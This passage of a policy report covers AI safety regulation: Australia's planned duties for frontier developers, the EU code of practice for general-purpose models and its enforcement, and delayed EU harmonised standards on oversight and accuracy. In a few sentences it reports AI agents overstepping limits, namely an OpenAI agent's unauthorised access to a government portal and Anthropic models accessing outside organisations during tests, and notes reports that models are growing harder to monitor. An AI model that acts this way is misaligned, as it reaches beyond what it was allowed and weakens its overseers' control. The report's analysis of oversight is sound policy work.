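Six months later, in June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government website, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service Portal. The government ordered a rapid review and accepted all 18 recommendations. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced binding duties for developers of the most advanced models and a new AI safety regulator to enforce them. Mills (2026) lists six duties in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*.

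| Duty announced in Australia | Nearest part of the White House Accord |
|---|---|
| Keep models secure during development and use | Internal controls |
| Identify and manage serious risks | Internal controls |
| Submit models to independent evaluation | Outside auditor, who assesses the company's controls |
| Notify the government rapidly of significant incidents | None |
| Publish safety and security frameworks | None |
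| Update practices as standards change | Regular meetings between the companies |

Only the two duties with no counterpart in the Accord give outsiders information. The incident helps explain why Australia wanted them. Australia's earlier guidance was mainly for domestic organisations adopting AI, and they could have followed every practice in it without preventing a foreign developer's agent from entering the portal.

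None of this is law yet. The government expects to introduce legislation in early 2027 but has not published a bill or settled which models the duties will cover, how quickly companies must report incidents, or how large the penalties will be. It has also suggested a criminal offence for AI companies that fail to prevent harm, but has not published a draft of that either. If the bill requires companies to publish frameworks but sets no minimum content, Australia will have the same difficulty with vague promises as California.

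A narrower disclosure duty will take effect sooner through privacy law. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must explain in their privacy policies what kinds of substantially automated decisions they make that significantly affect people, and what personal information they use in them. Serious and repeated breaches of the Act can cost up to A$50 million. Companies that use AI also remain subject to consumer law and workplace safety law.

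Enforcing the frontier duties will be harder than enforcing the privacy rule. None of the leading frontier developers has its headquarters in Australia, so the regulator's main leverage will be over companies that want to sell there. The regulator could, for example, make independent evaluation a condition of offering a model to Australians. That condition wouldn't cover an experimental agent that a company runs on its own computers abroad and doesn't offer to anyone, so the bill would have to apply to conduct outside Australia that causes harm inside it.

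## The EU code of practice for general-purpose models

Australia is still drafting its rules for foreign developers, but the European Union already has binding ones. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The duties for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Act leaves most of the technical detail to a voluntary code of practice. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) describes the code as the first major effort of its kind in the world.

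### From two articles to a code

Article 53 of the Act covers every developer of a general-purpose model. It requires technical documentation for the authorities, information for firms that build products on the model, a copyright policy, and a public summary of the training content. Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against attack and theft.

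Articles 53 and 55 are short. Article 55, for example, calls for evaluations that reflect "the state of the art" but names no test. The Commission therefore appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a code, which it published on 10 July 2025 after nine months of work. The chapters on transparency and copyright show any developer how to comply with Article 53, and the chapter on safety and security does the same for Article 55.

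*Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the code's full text. A company can use the code to show that it complies with the AI Act, but following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. This makes the code legally weaker than a harmonised standard, which gives companies that follow it a presumption of conformity.

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 that have signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). The major Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

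A company that doesn't sign the code has the same legal duties, but must show that it meets them through "alternative adequate means". The Commission's guidelines suggest a gap analysis, in which the company compares its measures with those in the code. xAI could write its own technical documentation, for instance, but would have to explain how it covers what the Act requires. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* confirms that the code influences how the Commission assesses companies that haven't signed it.

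Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The accusation has some merit, since the code is the benchmark for everyone and so is less voluntary than it looks. But the duties come from the Act, and without a code companies would have known even less about how to meet them.

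### The Model Documentation Form

The transparency chapter includes a form for recording the information that Article 53 requires. Signatories can use a different layout, but they must have recorded all of the information by the time they put a model on the EU market. They must keep the record up to date and retain earlier versions for ten years after the model's release. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

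The code's documentation form shows who may receive each item. Its contents follow two annexes to the AI Act, one listing information for authorities and the other listing information for firms that build on the model.

| Recipient | Main items | When they receive them |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that build on the model | Release date, licence, permitted uses, types of input and output, technical requirements for integration, type and origin of the training data | As part of the developer's documentation; answers to further necessary questions normally within 14 days |
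| AI Office, and national authorities through it | Most of the above, plus design choices and the reasons for them, how the developer obtained and selected data, checks for bias, computing power and energy use | Only when the AI Office asks |
| The public | Contact details for requesting information | When the model goes on the market |

The Commission's AI Office has sole authority to enforce these rules, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). When it requests items from the form, it must state the legal basis and purpose, and it can request only what is strictly necessary for its work. A developer could therefore complete the form correctly and keep it for ten years without any official reading it.

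Toward authorities, this is more a duty to keep records than to disclose them. It is still useful because developers have to write down their design choices while their engineers remember them. Officials also know which facts they can request, whereas ordinary model cards have no consistent headings.

The duty to answer other firms is more demanding. If a company building a hiring tool needs to know how well a model handles Polish, the model's developer must tell the company, subject to protection for trade secrets. But the code only "encourages" developers to consider publishing any of this information.

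### What the safety chapter requires

The safety chapter turns Article 55 into ten commitments. For each model, a signatory has to go through four steps before release:

1. Identify the systemic risks. The developer must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and must also look for other risks.
2. Analyse each risk through evaluations, including open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
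3. Decide whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria written in advance and leaving a safety margin.
4. If it is not acceptable, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The developer may proceed only once the risk is acceptable.

Most of the voluntary frameworks that SaferAI scored had no provision for looking beyond the listed risks.

The criteria belong in a safety framework. For the four listed risks, the framework must divide a model's abilities into measurable tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It must also describe the safeguards for each tier and estimate when the developer expects to reach the next one. Because tiers must be measurable, the AI Office could ask how anyone would measure a threshold such as Google DeepMind's for AI that accelerates research, which no longer includes the figure of 2x.

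The developer still chooses the tiers. One company could set its limit at a model that can guide a novice through every step of making a known pathogen, while another could set it at a model that makes novices 20% more likely to succeed. Both tiers are measurable, but the first allows a far more dangerous model. To object to it, the AI Office would have to argue that the tier isn't "appropriate", the code's word.

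The developer must give the AI Office a Model Report before putting the model on the market. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the detailed requirements. The report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning fail. These conditions give officials something specific to watch for after the release. For instance, a company might write that its case depends on users being unable to remove a filter.

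Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released model, to its written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. A developer is exempt if it shows that the model is about as safe as an existing one, or safer. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and usually can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. None of the frameworks SaferAI examined included these protections for outside testers.

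After a serious incident, the deadline for an initial report depends on the harm and runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

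A developer in California has no duty to report stolen weights until someone is hurt. The European code has no such condition, so it would also be much better suited to an event like the attack on Hugging Face.

The developer must review its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason, such as a near miss, to think the framework is no longer adequate. The review must list every time the developer failed to follow the framework and explain why. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog, though Zhu's study showed how much a changelog can omit. The developer must send the AI Office the unredacted framework, and any update, within five business days of confirming it. The measure that sets this deadline doesn't mention the yearly review, so officials may have to ask for the list of failures.

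### Commitment 8: who is responsible?

Commitment 8 requires companies to assign responsibility internally. It needed a separate study, although it sounds easier to understand than a requirement about biological weapons. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) appeared on 28 October, more than 15 months after the code and almost three months after enforcement began.

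The commitment has three measures. Measure 8.1 requires a company to define and assign responsibilities, Measure 8.2 to give the people concerned enough staff, money, information and computing power, and Measure 8.3 to promote a healthy attitude to risk. The study concentrates on the first, where it finds the greatest need for clarification. Measure 8.1 names four responsibilities:

| Responsibility | In plain words | Who might have it |
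|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company handles risk | A committee of the board |
| Ownership | Manage the risk in daily work | The head of research or product |
| Support and monitoring | Help the owners and keep watch on them | A chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Check independently that the arrangements work | Internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate |

The study applies the usual methods of European legal interpretation, looking at the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the provision. It also considers two general principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile*, which holds that a provision should have practical effect. It then compares the measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries and uses the result to set priorities and draw up a detailed checklist.

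The words "if available" in Measure 8.1 show why this can be necessary. The measure requires signatories to assign responsibilities to internal and external assurance providers "if available". On the ordinary meaning of those words, a large developer that has never hired an outside auditor could argue that it has none available and therefore has nothing to assign.

The surrounding text, however, supports a stricter reading, because Measure 8.2 requires appropriate resources, and a company can hardly rely on a shortage it created by not spending money. The measure's purpose also supports this reading, since the board needs to hear from someone with no stake in the product. Proportionality might still excuse a small start-up. The stricter reading seems better for a large company, but a manager who reads only the measure could reasonably miss it.

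Schuett and colleagues recommended this order, with the open-ended duty first and the detail later, but it meant that companies had to assign these roles before the guidance existed. The checklist is also not binding, since only the EU's courts can settle what the Act requires. An organisation chart is relatively easy to inspect, whereas terms such as "appropriate" safety margin will probably need much more interpretation, with less experience from other industries to draw on.

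### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now:

- demand documents and information
- obtain access to a model and evaluate it
- require a developer to reduce a risk
- restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it
- impose fines

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. California's limit, by comparison, is $1 million per violation. A company can be fined just for refusing to answer an information request (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*).

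On its help page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with developers "a first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't sufficient.

The Commission first used those powers in the week of 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed on 26 August that the first requests had gone out that week, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, gives the exact date as 24 August. Some reports suggest 1 September, but that was when the Commission discussed requests it had already sent, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new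 AI powers* (2026).

More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests. Many of the questions concerned copyright, and some went to companies that had not published their summary of training content. Certain developers of the most advanced models also had to explain:

- how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model
- how much access they give outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside
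- how they monitor the use of a model after release

After the summer's incidents, OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act, Euractiv reports, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could even recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

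In October Virkkunen disclosed information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered about the incidents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents had happened, how they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

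Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. One reason for doubt is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and these agents were taking part in tests. The code covers a model's whole life, including development, but it can't extend the law it explains. The exemption would be harder to claim for a model already on sale, and one of the two OpenAI models was reportedly the company's flagship, Sol. If the exemption applies, the EU's strongest powers would not cover some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development.

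No fine, recall or formal evaluation appears to have become public by early December. Four months is a short time for such a case, but staffing may also be a constraint. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Agence Europe reported that Virkkunen had told the European Parliament that more than 40 of the AI Office's roughly 140 staff worked in its AI safety unit, so the two figures may count slightly different groups.

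The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 people in the safety unit and assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. They warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years, and asked the Commission to update that threshold or create a quick way to contest it.

A panel of 60 independent experts advises the Commission's AI Office, and Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is its lead scientific adviser. The Office has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, which the drafters had requested, and another for firms that build on general-purpose models. The Commission announced these arrangements in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

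### Self-declaration, secrecy and burden

Critics mainly complain that the AI Office depends on what developers choose to tell it. Three campaign groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, told EU leaders in a letter that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. Uuk reports that they want the EU to be able to verify such claims independently, including computing power figures and evaluation results.

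*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that access alone won't solve this, because developers also decide what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make developers disclose these choices without dictating them. The framework and Model Report already contain some of the reasoning, so the greatest benefit would be letting outsiders compare companies.

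GovAI finds the same problem in biological risk, where developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. If one company compares novices using its model with novices using a search engine, and another compares its model with experts, the AI Office can't use their results to rank the two models. GovAI also finds that developers give less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, which offer a model to selected users on different terms than to the general public.

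The Commission's best answer to critics is that it can evaluate a model itself, so it no longer has to accept what developers declare. This is an advantage over California, which can't order a test. But the power will reassure critics only once the Commission has used it, and a small unit can repeat only a few of the tests reported to it.

Secrecy also limits outside checks. The AI Office sees full frameworks and Model Reports, but signatories publish only summaries, and only "as necessary". The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework because OpenAI had published the relevant table. If a similar table existed only in a European filing, outside groups could not compare it with the company's conduct. The EU's arrangement gives officials more information than California's does, but makes it harder for the public to check the officials' work.

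Companies have the opposite worry. During the drafting, some objected that broad access for outside evaluators went far beyond existing practice. They also asked the drafters to cut routine updates and narrow what companies had to report about data and computing power. Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Developers also have reason to worry about leaks, since an office that holds security details from every leading developer would attract spies.

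The Commission replies that signing the code reduces paperwork and gives companies more legal certainty than proving compliance in another way. Officials who receive the documentation must keep it confidential and protect it against cyberattacks. The final code also allows smaller companies to give less detail, and lets developers give evaluators access on their own premises or hardware. These protections are reasonable, but the promise of legal certainty is less convincing because a measure about job responsibilities needs its own legal study.

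According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed the more direct remedy of putting EU safety teams inside the laboratories. These teams could watch evaluations as they happen and ask why a developer stopped testing. But they would take scarce experts away from Brussels, and many of the laboratories are in the United States, where EU officials have no right to enter without the company's consent.

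## Europe's technical standards for high-risk systems

Companies that build high-risk systems are supposed to get a presumption of conformity from harmonised standards, which spell out the AI Act's requirements in technical detail. This protection is stronger than what a developer gets from signing the EU's code of practice, which gives no such presumption. By early December 2026, only one harmonised standard had legal effect, and the EU had postponed by a year or more the duties that the standards support.

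The Act treats an AI system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when it is used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, public benefits, law enforcement or border control. The second is when the system is a product covered by specific EU safety law, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside safety assessment, as some medical devices do. The company that builds the system is the provider, and the organisation that uses it is the deployer.

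### How a harmonised standard works

Since the 1980s, the legislature has stated the goal in European product law, and engineers have written the specification. The law on toys, for example, requires that toys for small children not be a choking hazard. The standard describes a small test cylinder, and a toy fails if a loose part fits inside it.

An AI standard goes through five steps:

1. The European Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations made up of national standards bodies.
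2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes a draft. Experts from companies, universities and civil society join through their national body.
3. The national bodies collect comments on the draft and vote on it, a stage known as the public enquiry.
4. After a further formal vote, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
5. The Commission checks the text against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

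Only the fifth step changes a provider's legal position. The European Commission explains that from then on, if a hiring tool follows the standard, an inspector who doubts its compliance has to show that it breaks the Act.

The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses, and an annex to each standard lists them. As with the code of practice, a provider can ignore a standard but then has to prove compliance another way.

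Without standards, some providers also lose the option of assessing their own systems. Under the Act, a company selling face recognition can do its own assessment only if it applies harmonised standards or an official substitute. Otherwise it must hire a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has approved to do such checks. Makers of some regulated products face a similar condition. Most other systems on the Annex III list, including hiring tools, go through self-assessment with or without standards, so a standard would be the main external benchmark for them.

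### Human oversight: from Article 14 to a draft

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Like the toy law, it sets a goal, but nobody has a test for that goal comparable to the test cylinder for toys.

JTC 21 at first put logging, transparency and human oversight into one draft, and has since split it into three. DIN, Germany's standards body, published its edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in August. The contents list shows that the part on human oversight closely follows the Article.

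| Goal in Article 14 | What the draft covers | Judgement that depends on the product |
|---|---|---|
| A person can oversee the system while it is in use | Three kinds of measure: review afterwards, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring | Which kind fits the danger, and how fast a person must react |
| Overseers understand the output | Tools for interpreting results, and training material | How much explanation a recruiter or a border guard needs |
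| Overseers don't trust the machine too readily (automation bias) | Awareness of this bias, and tests for it | How often a reviewer may wrongly accept the system's answer |
| Overseers can disregard, override, reverse or stop the system | A function for each, including a switch to a safe state | What a safe state is for this system |
| Two people normally confirm a biometric identification | A technical block on unreviewed matches, and rules on reviewers' independence and competence | Fairly little, since the Article itself sets the number |

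BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft's scope as "not specific to any particular sector". A standard this general can require a provider to work out a reaction time for each danger, but it can hardly set one figure that suits both a CV filter and a border check.

A recruiter who has to confirm 600 automatic rejections in an eight-hour day would have 48 seconds for each applicant. The draft has a clause on overload, so a provider would have to consider this problem. Whether 48 seconds is enough depends on what the recruiter can see and how often the filter is wrong, and the provider knows most about both. The draft also has a clause on measures the provider leaves to the deployer, which raises the question of who is responsible if an employer hires too few reviewers.

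The draft may change, because the comment period ended only on 7 October. Spain's AI authority, AESIA (2025), has already cited the earlier combined draft as a reference in its recommendations on human oversight, which are for use until the harmonised standards are approved.

### Accuracy without a fixed number

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy". Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025), the standard for this requirement must make providers "select, declare, and reliably measure and validate" their accuracy metrics and levels. It must also offer metrics for particular kinds of system where this is justified. Providers would therefore often choose both the metric and the level of accuracy, within whatever limits the standard sets.

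Whether a system looks good or terrible can depend on which measure is used. Suppose a tool screens 100,000 benefit claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. It catches 900 of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 4,950 (5%) of the honest ones. The tool classifies about 95% of all claims correctly, but about 85% of the claims it flags are honest. A tool that flagged nothing would classify 99% of claims correctly and catch no fraud.

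The Commission seems to have seen this danger, because its request defines accuracy as the ability to do the task the system was designed for and warns against confusing this with the statistical measure. This rules out simply using the statistical measure, but it doesn't settle how many innocent people a benefits office may investigate for each fraud it finds, which is partly a question of fairness.

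### Two missed deadlines

The Commission sent its first request in May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act. It asked for standards in ten areas by April 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays.

CEN and CENELEC missed the April deadline. On 23 June 2025 the Commission replaced the request with one that matched the final Act and extended the deadline to 31 August because, it said, the subject was technically complex and novel. The new deadline was only ten weeks away, and the standards bodies missed it too.

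In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures that their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes as exceptional and temporary. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The larger working groups would then receive each draft for information and final comments. If the public enquiry went well, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and publish. They aimed to have the standards by the last quarter of 2026.

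When the bodies skip the vote to save time, they leave the comments from the enquiry for the next edition. A national body that supports a draft but finds a technical mistake in it may therefore see the mistake published, and companies could build products around it before the next edition corrects it. The Commission could still refuse to cite the faulty text, but that would cause further delay.

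Hundreds of experts from 35 countries were already in heated debates over the committee's working methods, participation rules and governance, according to Adam Leon Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*. Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium and works on AI standards, sees a tension between meeting the legal deadline and getting sound standards that most participants accept. CEN and CENELEC replied to such concerns in advance by pointing out that the public enquiry stays open to everyone, but people who comment on a finished draft usually have less influence than those who write it.

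### One standard out of ten areas

The first standard to complete the process was EN 18286, on quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision citing it.

The others are at earlier stages. The logging draft went to public enquiry on 28 May, according to CEN's *prEN 18229-1* catalogue entry. In July, Slovenia's standards body, SIST, issued two more drafts, *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the second of which covers cybersecurity. A second logging standard, based on an international text, is planned for publication on 14 June 2027, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* entry.

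| Subject | Standard | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published and cited |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft, July 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft, in enquiry from May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Draft |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Draft; German comment period closed in October 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft, July 2026 |
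| Data quality, accuracy, robustness, conformity assessment | Several | In development |

EN 18286 is useful, but it covers quality management, the least contentious subject. It sets out how a provider should organise its work, including procedures, responsibilities and checks after a product is on sale. The Commission asked for a new text because the existing international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, has different goals from the Act. A company that follows EN 18286 can presume that its quality management complies with Article 17, but not that its product meets the Act's requirements for accuracy or human oversight.

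Standards for most of the ten areas now look set to miss the late-2026 target. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, several months before the second logging standard is due, so the Commission will probably have to renew the request.

### The law waits for the standards

The EU responded by moving its own deadlines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act dated 8 July and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives as reasons the late standards and member states' delays in setting up the authorities that will enforce the rules.

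| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses on the Annex III list, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission wanted to link the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support, but the final text sets fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around these dates, and no one has a reason to drag out the drafting to delay the law. However, the duties will begin even if the standards are not ready.

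The new timetable is tight. The Commission cited EN 18286 about three months after its adoption. If the second logging standard appears on schedule in June 2027 and the Commission cites it as quickly, providers will have roughly eleven weeks between its citation and the December deadline.

The 16-month postponement also lets more systems avoid the new requirements. A system lawfully on the market before the new date can stay on sale without meeting them, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. An employer could therefore keep using an old CV filter well after 2027, although discrimination and data protection law would still apply to it. The exemption also gives providers some reason to launch early and then change their systems as little as possible.

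The amendment also requires the Commission to ask the standards bodies for further standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and other product laws together, such as when an AI system is in a medical device. The EU wants these to build on the harmonised standards for the AI Act, nearly all of which are still missing.

### The Commission's fallback

Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, depart from the request, or deliver standards that don't adequately address fundamental rights. There must also be no cited standard for the requirement, and none expected within a reasonable period. A system that follows a common specification gets the same presumption of conformity. The 2026 amendment left Article 41 in place.

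The missed August 2025 deadline seems to satisfy one condition. The other is more doubtful because most drafts are now progressing, so the Commission can hardly say that no standard is coming.

Writing the specifications in Brussels might not be quicker either. The Commission was due to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026 on which systems count as high-risk. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reports that the Commission missed this date and that officials wanted more time to incorporate stakeholders' comments. If explaining the Act's categories took longer than expected, writing measurable tests for human oversight would probably take longer still. The fallback is more useful as a threat, or for one or two requirements where the committee can't agree.

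### Why the standards are late

People involved in the work mostly blame the delays on its difficulty. Smith argues that the EU asked for standards in areas with no established practice, and that a very large and diverse committee has to reach consensus on them. The standards' progress fits this account. Quality management, where organisations have decades of experience, came first, and accuracy and robustness are still in development.

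Novelty can't fully explain the delays. Smith also lists earlier ones, including the revision of the European cement standard, which has taken more than a decade. Cement is a familiar product, so the procedure itself must be slow. Events after October 2025 also suggest this. Once a small group took over the six most delayed drafts, several drafts reached public comment between May and August 2026. CEN and CENELEC did not name the six in their announcement, so the link is plausible but unproven.

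A shortage of resources probably made things worse. Smith mentions the standards bodies' limited means. According to the Commission, its main fellowship programme for digital standards, StandICT.eu, has paid over €7 million to more than 900 European experts, or about €8,000 each. That might cover travel and a few weeks of work, whereas a large company can pay an employee to attend every meeting. The difference affects who takes part as well as how fast the work goes.

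This raises the suspicion that industry has shaped the standards to suit itself. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (June 2026) says that companies in the working groups have incentives to keep specifications loose. Those incentives are real, but they explain vague standards better than late ones. Delay also hurts companies that want to sell high-risk systems, because proving compliance without standards is more complex and expensive, though companies that would rather see the law postponed have an interest in delay. An incentive isn't evidence of what happened in the committee, and industry wasn't the only group involved. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

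### Engineers, lawyers and the missing vocabulary

The main argument in the Just Security article is that writing a standard under the AI Act requires fluency in the languages of both engineering and law, which few people have. Engineers think about how systems fail and how to test them, while lawyers think about who is responsible and what a person can do about an unfair decision. Articles 14 and 15 conflict, for example, because the most accurate version of a system may be one that people can't effectively oversee. The Act leaves it to the standards to specify what a provider should do in that case.

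When the specification is missing, the provider has to decide what "appropriate" means because it is closest to the system. It writes down which error rate it accepts and how people review the results. If the system later harms someone, courts and regulators will look at that document because they have little else to compare the system with, so the provider's choices can gradually define what the law requires.

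The article takes an American example from hiring. Title VII, part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, bans employment practices that unjustifiably put people at a disadvantage because of race, sex and some other characteristics, but doesn't say how to measure that disadvantage. Federal guidelines explained how in 1978, for the paper-and-pencil tests of the time. Under their best-known rule of thumb, it is generally a warning sign if one group's pass rate is less than 80% of another's. For example, if 60% of men and 45% of women pass a test, the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. No agency has written equivalent guidelines for hiring tools that use machine learning, so the makers of these tools decide for themselves how to measure disadvantage.

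This case supports the argument and offers some hope, because the 1978 guidelines turned a legal idea into arithmetic that an employer could do on one sheet of paper. The guidelines came 14 years after the statute. Few people would want to wait that long again, but by comparison the European committee isn't unusually slow.

The second example is Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a 2022 bill that lapsed when Parliament's session ended in 2025. It left terms such as "high-impact" to be defined in later regulations, and critics from industry, unions and universities objected that they couldn't judge a law whose actual rules didn't exist yet. Their objections show the political risk of postponing the details, though they were not the only cause of the bill's failure. The case is weaker evidence for a vocabulary gap, since the government could have left out the details for other reasons.

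Just Security also points to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where the tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. Parents with immigrant backgrounds suffered disproportionately. No published standard set an acceptable error rate that could have exposed the problem early. A standard alone might not have stopped an authority determined to pursue fraud, but it would have given parents, journalists and judges a figure to cite.

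The article proposes testing any rule by whether a regulator can use it to judge a provider against something other than the provider's own choices. The planned accuracy standard only partly passes this test. An inspector could check whether a company measured what it declared. But to object to the declared level, the inspector would need metrics and thresholds for that kind of system, and the Commission asked for those only "where justified".

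To narrow the gap, Just Security proposes that technical and legal staff draft each provision together, instead of one group writing it and the other reviewing it afterwards. That would help with the next law, but the AI Act is already written, so there the two groups have to work together in the standards committee.

### Private bodies and fundamental rights

Writing standards for hiring and policing requires larger judgements about how much safety is worth than setting the size of a test cylinder does. The Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC to help minimise risks to fundamental rights, but these are unelected private organisations, and most of their experience is with the safety of physical products.

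A hiring tool's errors may fall unevenly on two groups of applicants. The provider could aim for equal pass rates or for equal error rates among qualified applicants, but it often can't achieve both. An engineer can calculate either figure, but choosing between them means deciding what equal treatment requires, which is normally a matter for legislatures and courts.

The EU has built in some safeguards. The request requires the bodies to gather expertise on fundamental rights and to report on how they involved civil society. Commission officials attend the committee's meetings but don't draft the standards, and the Commission reviews the result before citing it. An authority can also rebut the presumption of conformity in a particular case. But these checks come from the executive and mostly operate late, when rejecting a standard would mean another delay. Review is also better suited to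 catching a clear mistake than a standard that avoids the hard question by leaving it to the provider.

Elected legislators had good reason not to set the thresholds themselves, because they would have had to write separate rules for dozens of products and amend them every time the technology changed. It would be reasonable for engineers to choose the methods of measurement and for public authorities to decide how much unequal error is acceptable. Common specifications offer a legal way to do this if the committee's answer is inadequate.

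### Paying to read the rules

Standards bodies sell their texts to fund their work. DIN lists the draft on human oversight from €105.20 and the draft on quality management, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), from €149.80. These prices are trivial for a bank but matter more to a small charity or a rejected job applicant who needs several standards to find out whether a company did what the law expects. During the comment period, people could also read the human oversight draft through the British standards body.

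In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about building materials in Ireland, that harmonised standards form part of EU law. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, then asked the Commission for copies of several standards, mostly on toy safety. When the Commission refused, they went to court. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in their favour, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure.

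The ruling gives people a right to request a standard from the Commission, but it doesn't make the standards bodies put their texts online for free. The Commission acknowledged in its 2025 request that this right may cover the AI standards. A person who wants to check a hiring tool can therefore obtain the standard without paying, but has to know that it exists, ask for it and wait.

Free access could reduce sales of standards, which help pay for drafting them, and a lack of resources is already one of the explanations for the delay. Public funding could replace the lost income. That seems a fair use of taxes, since companies need the standards to get a legal advantage and the public needs them to know what the law means.

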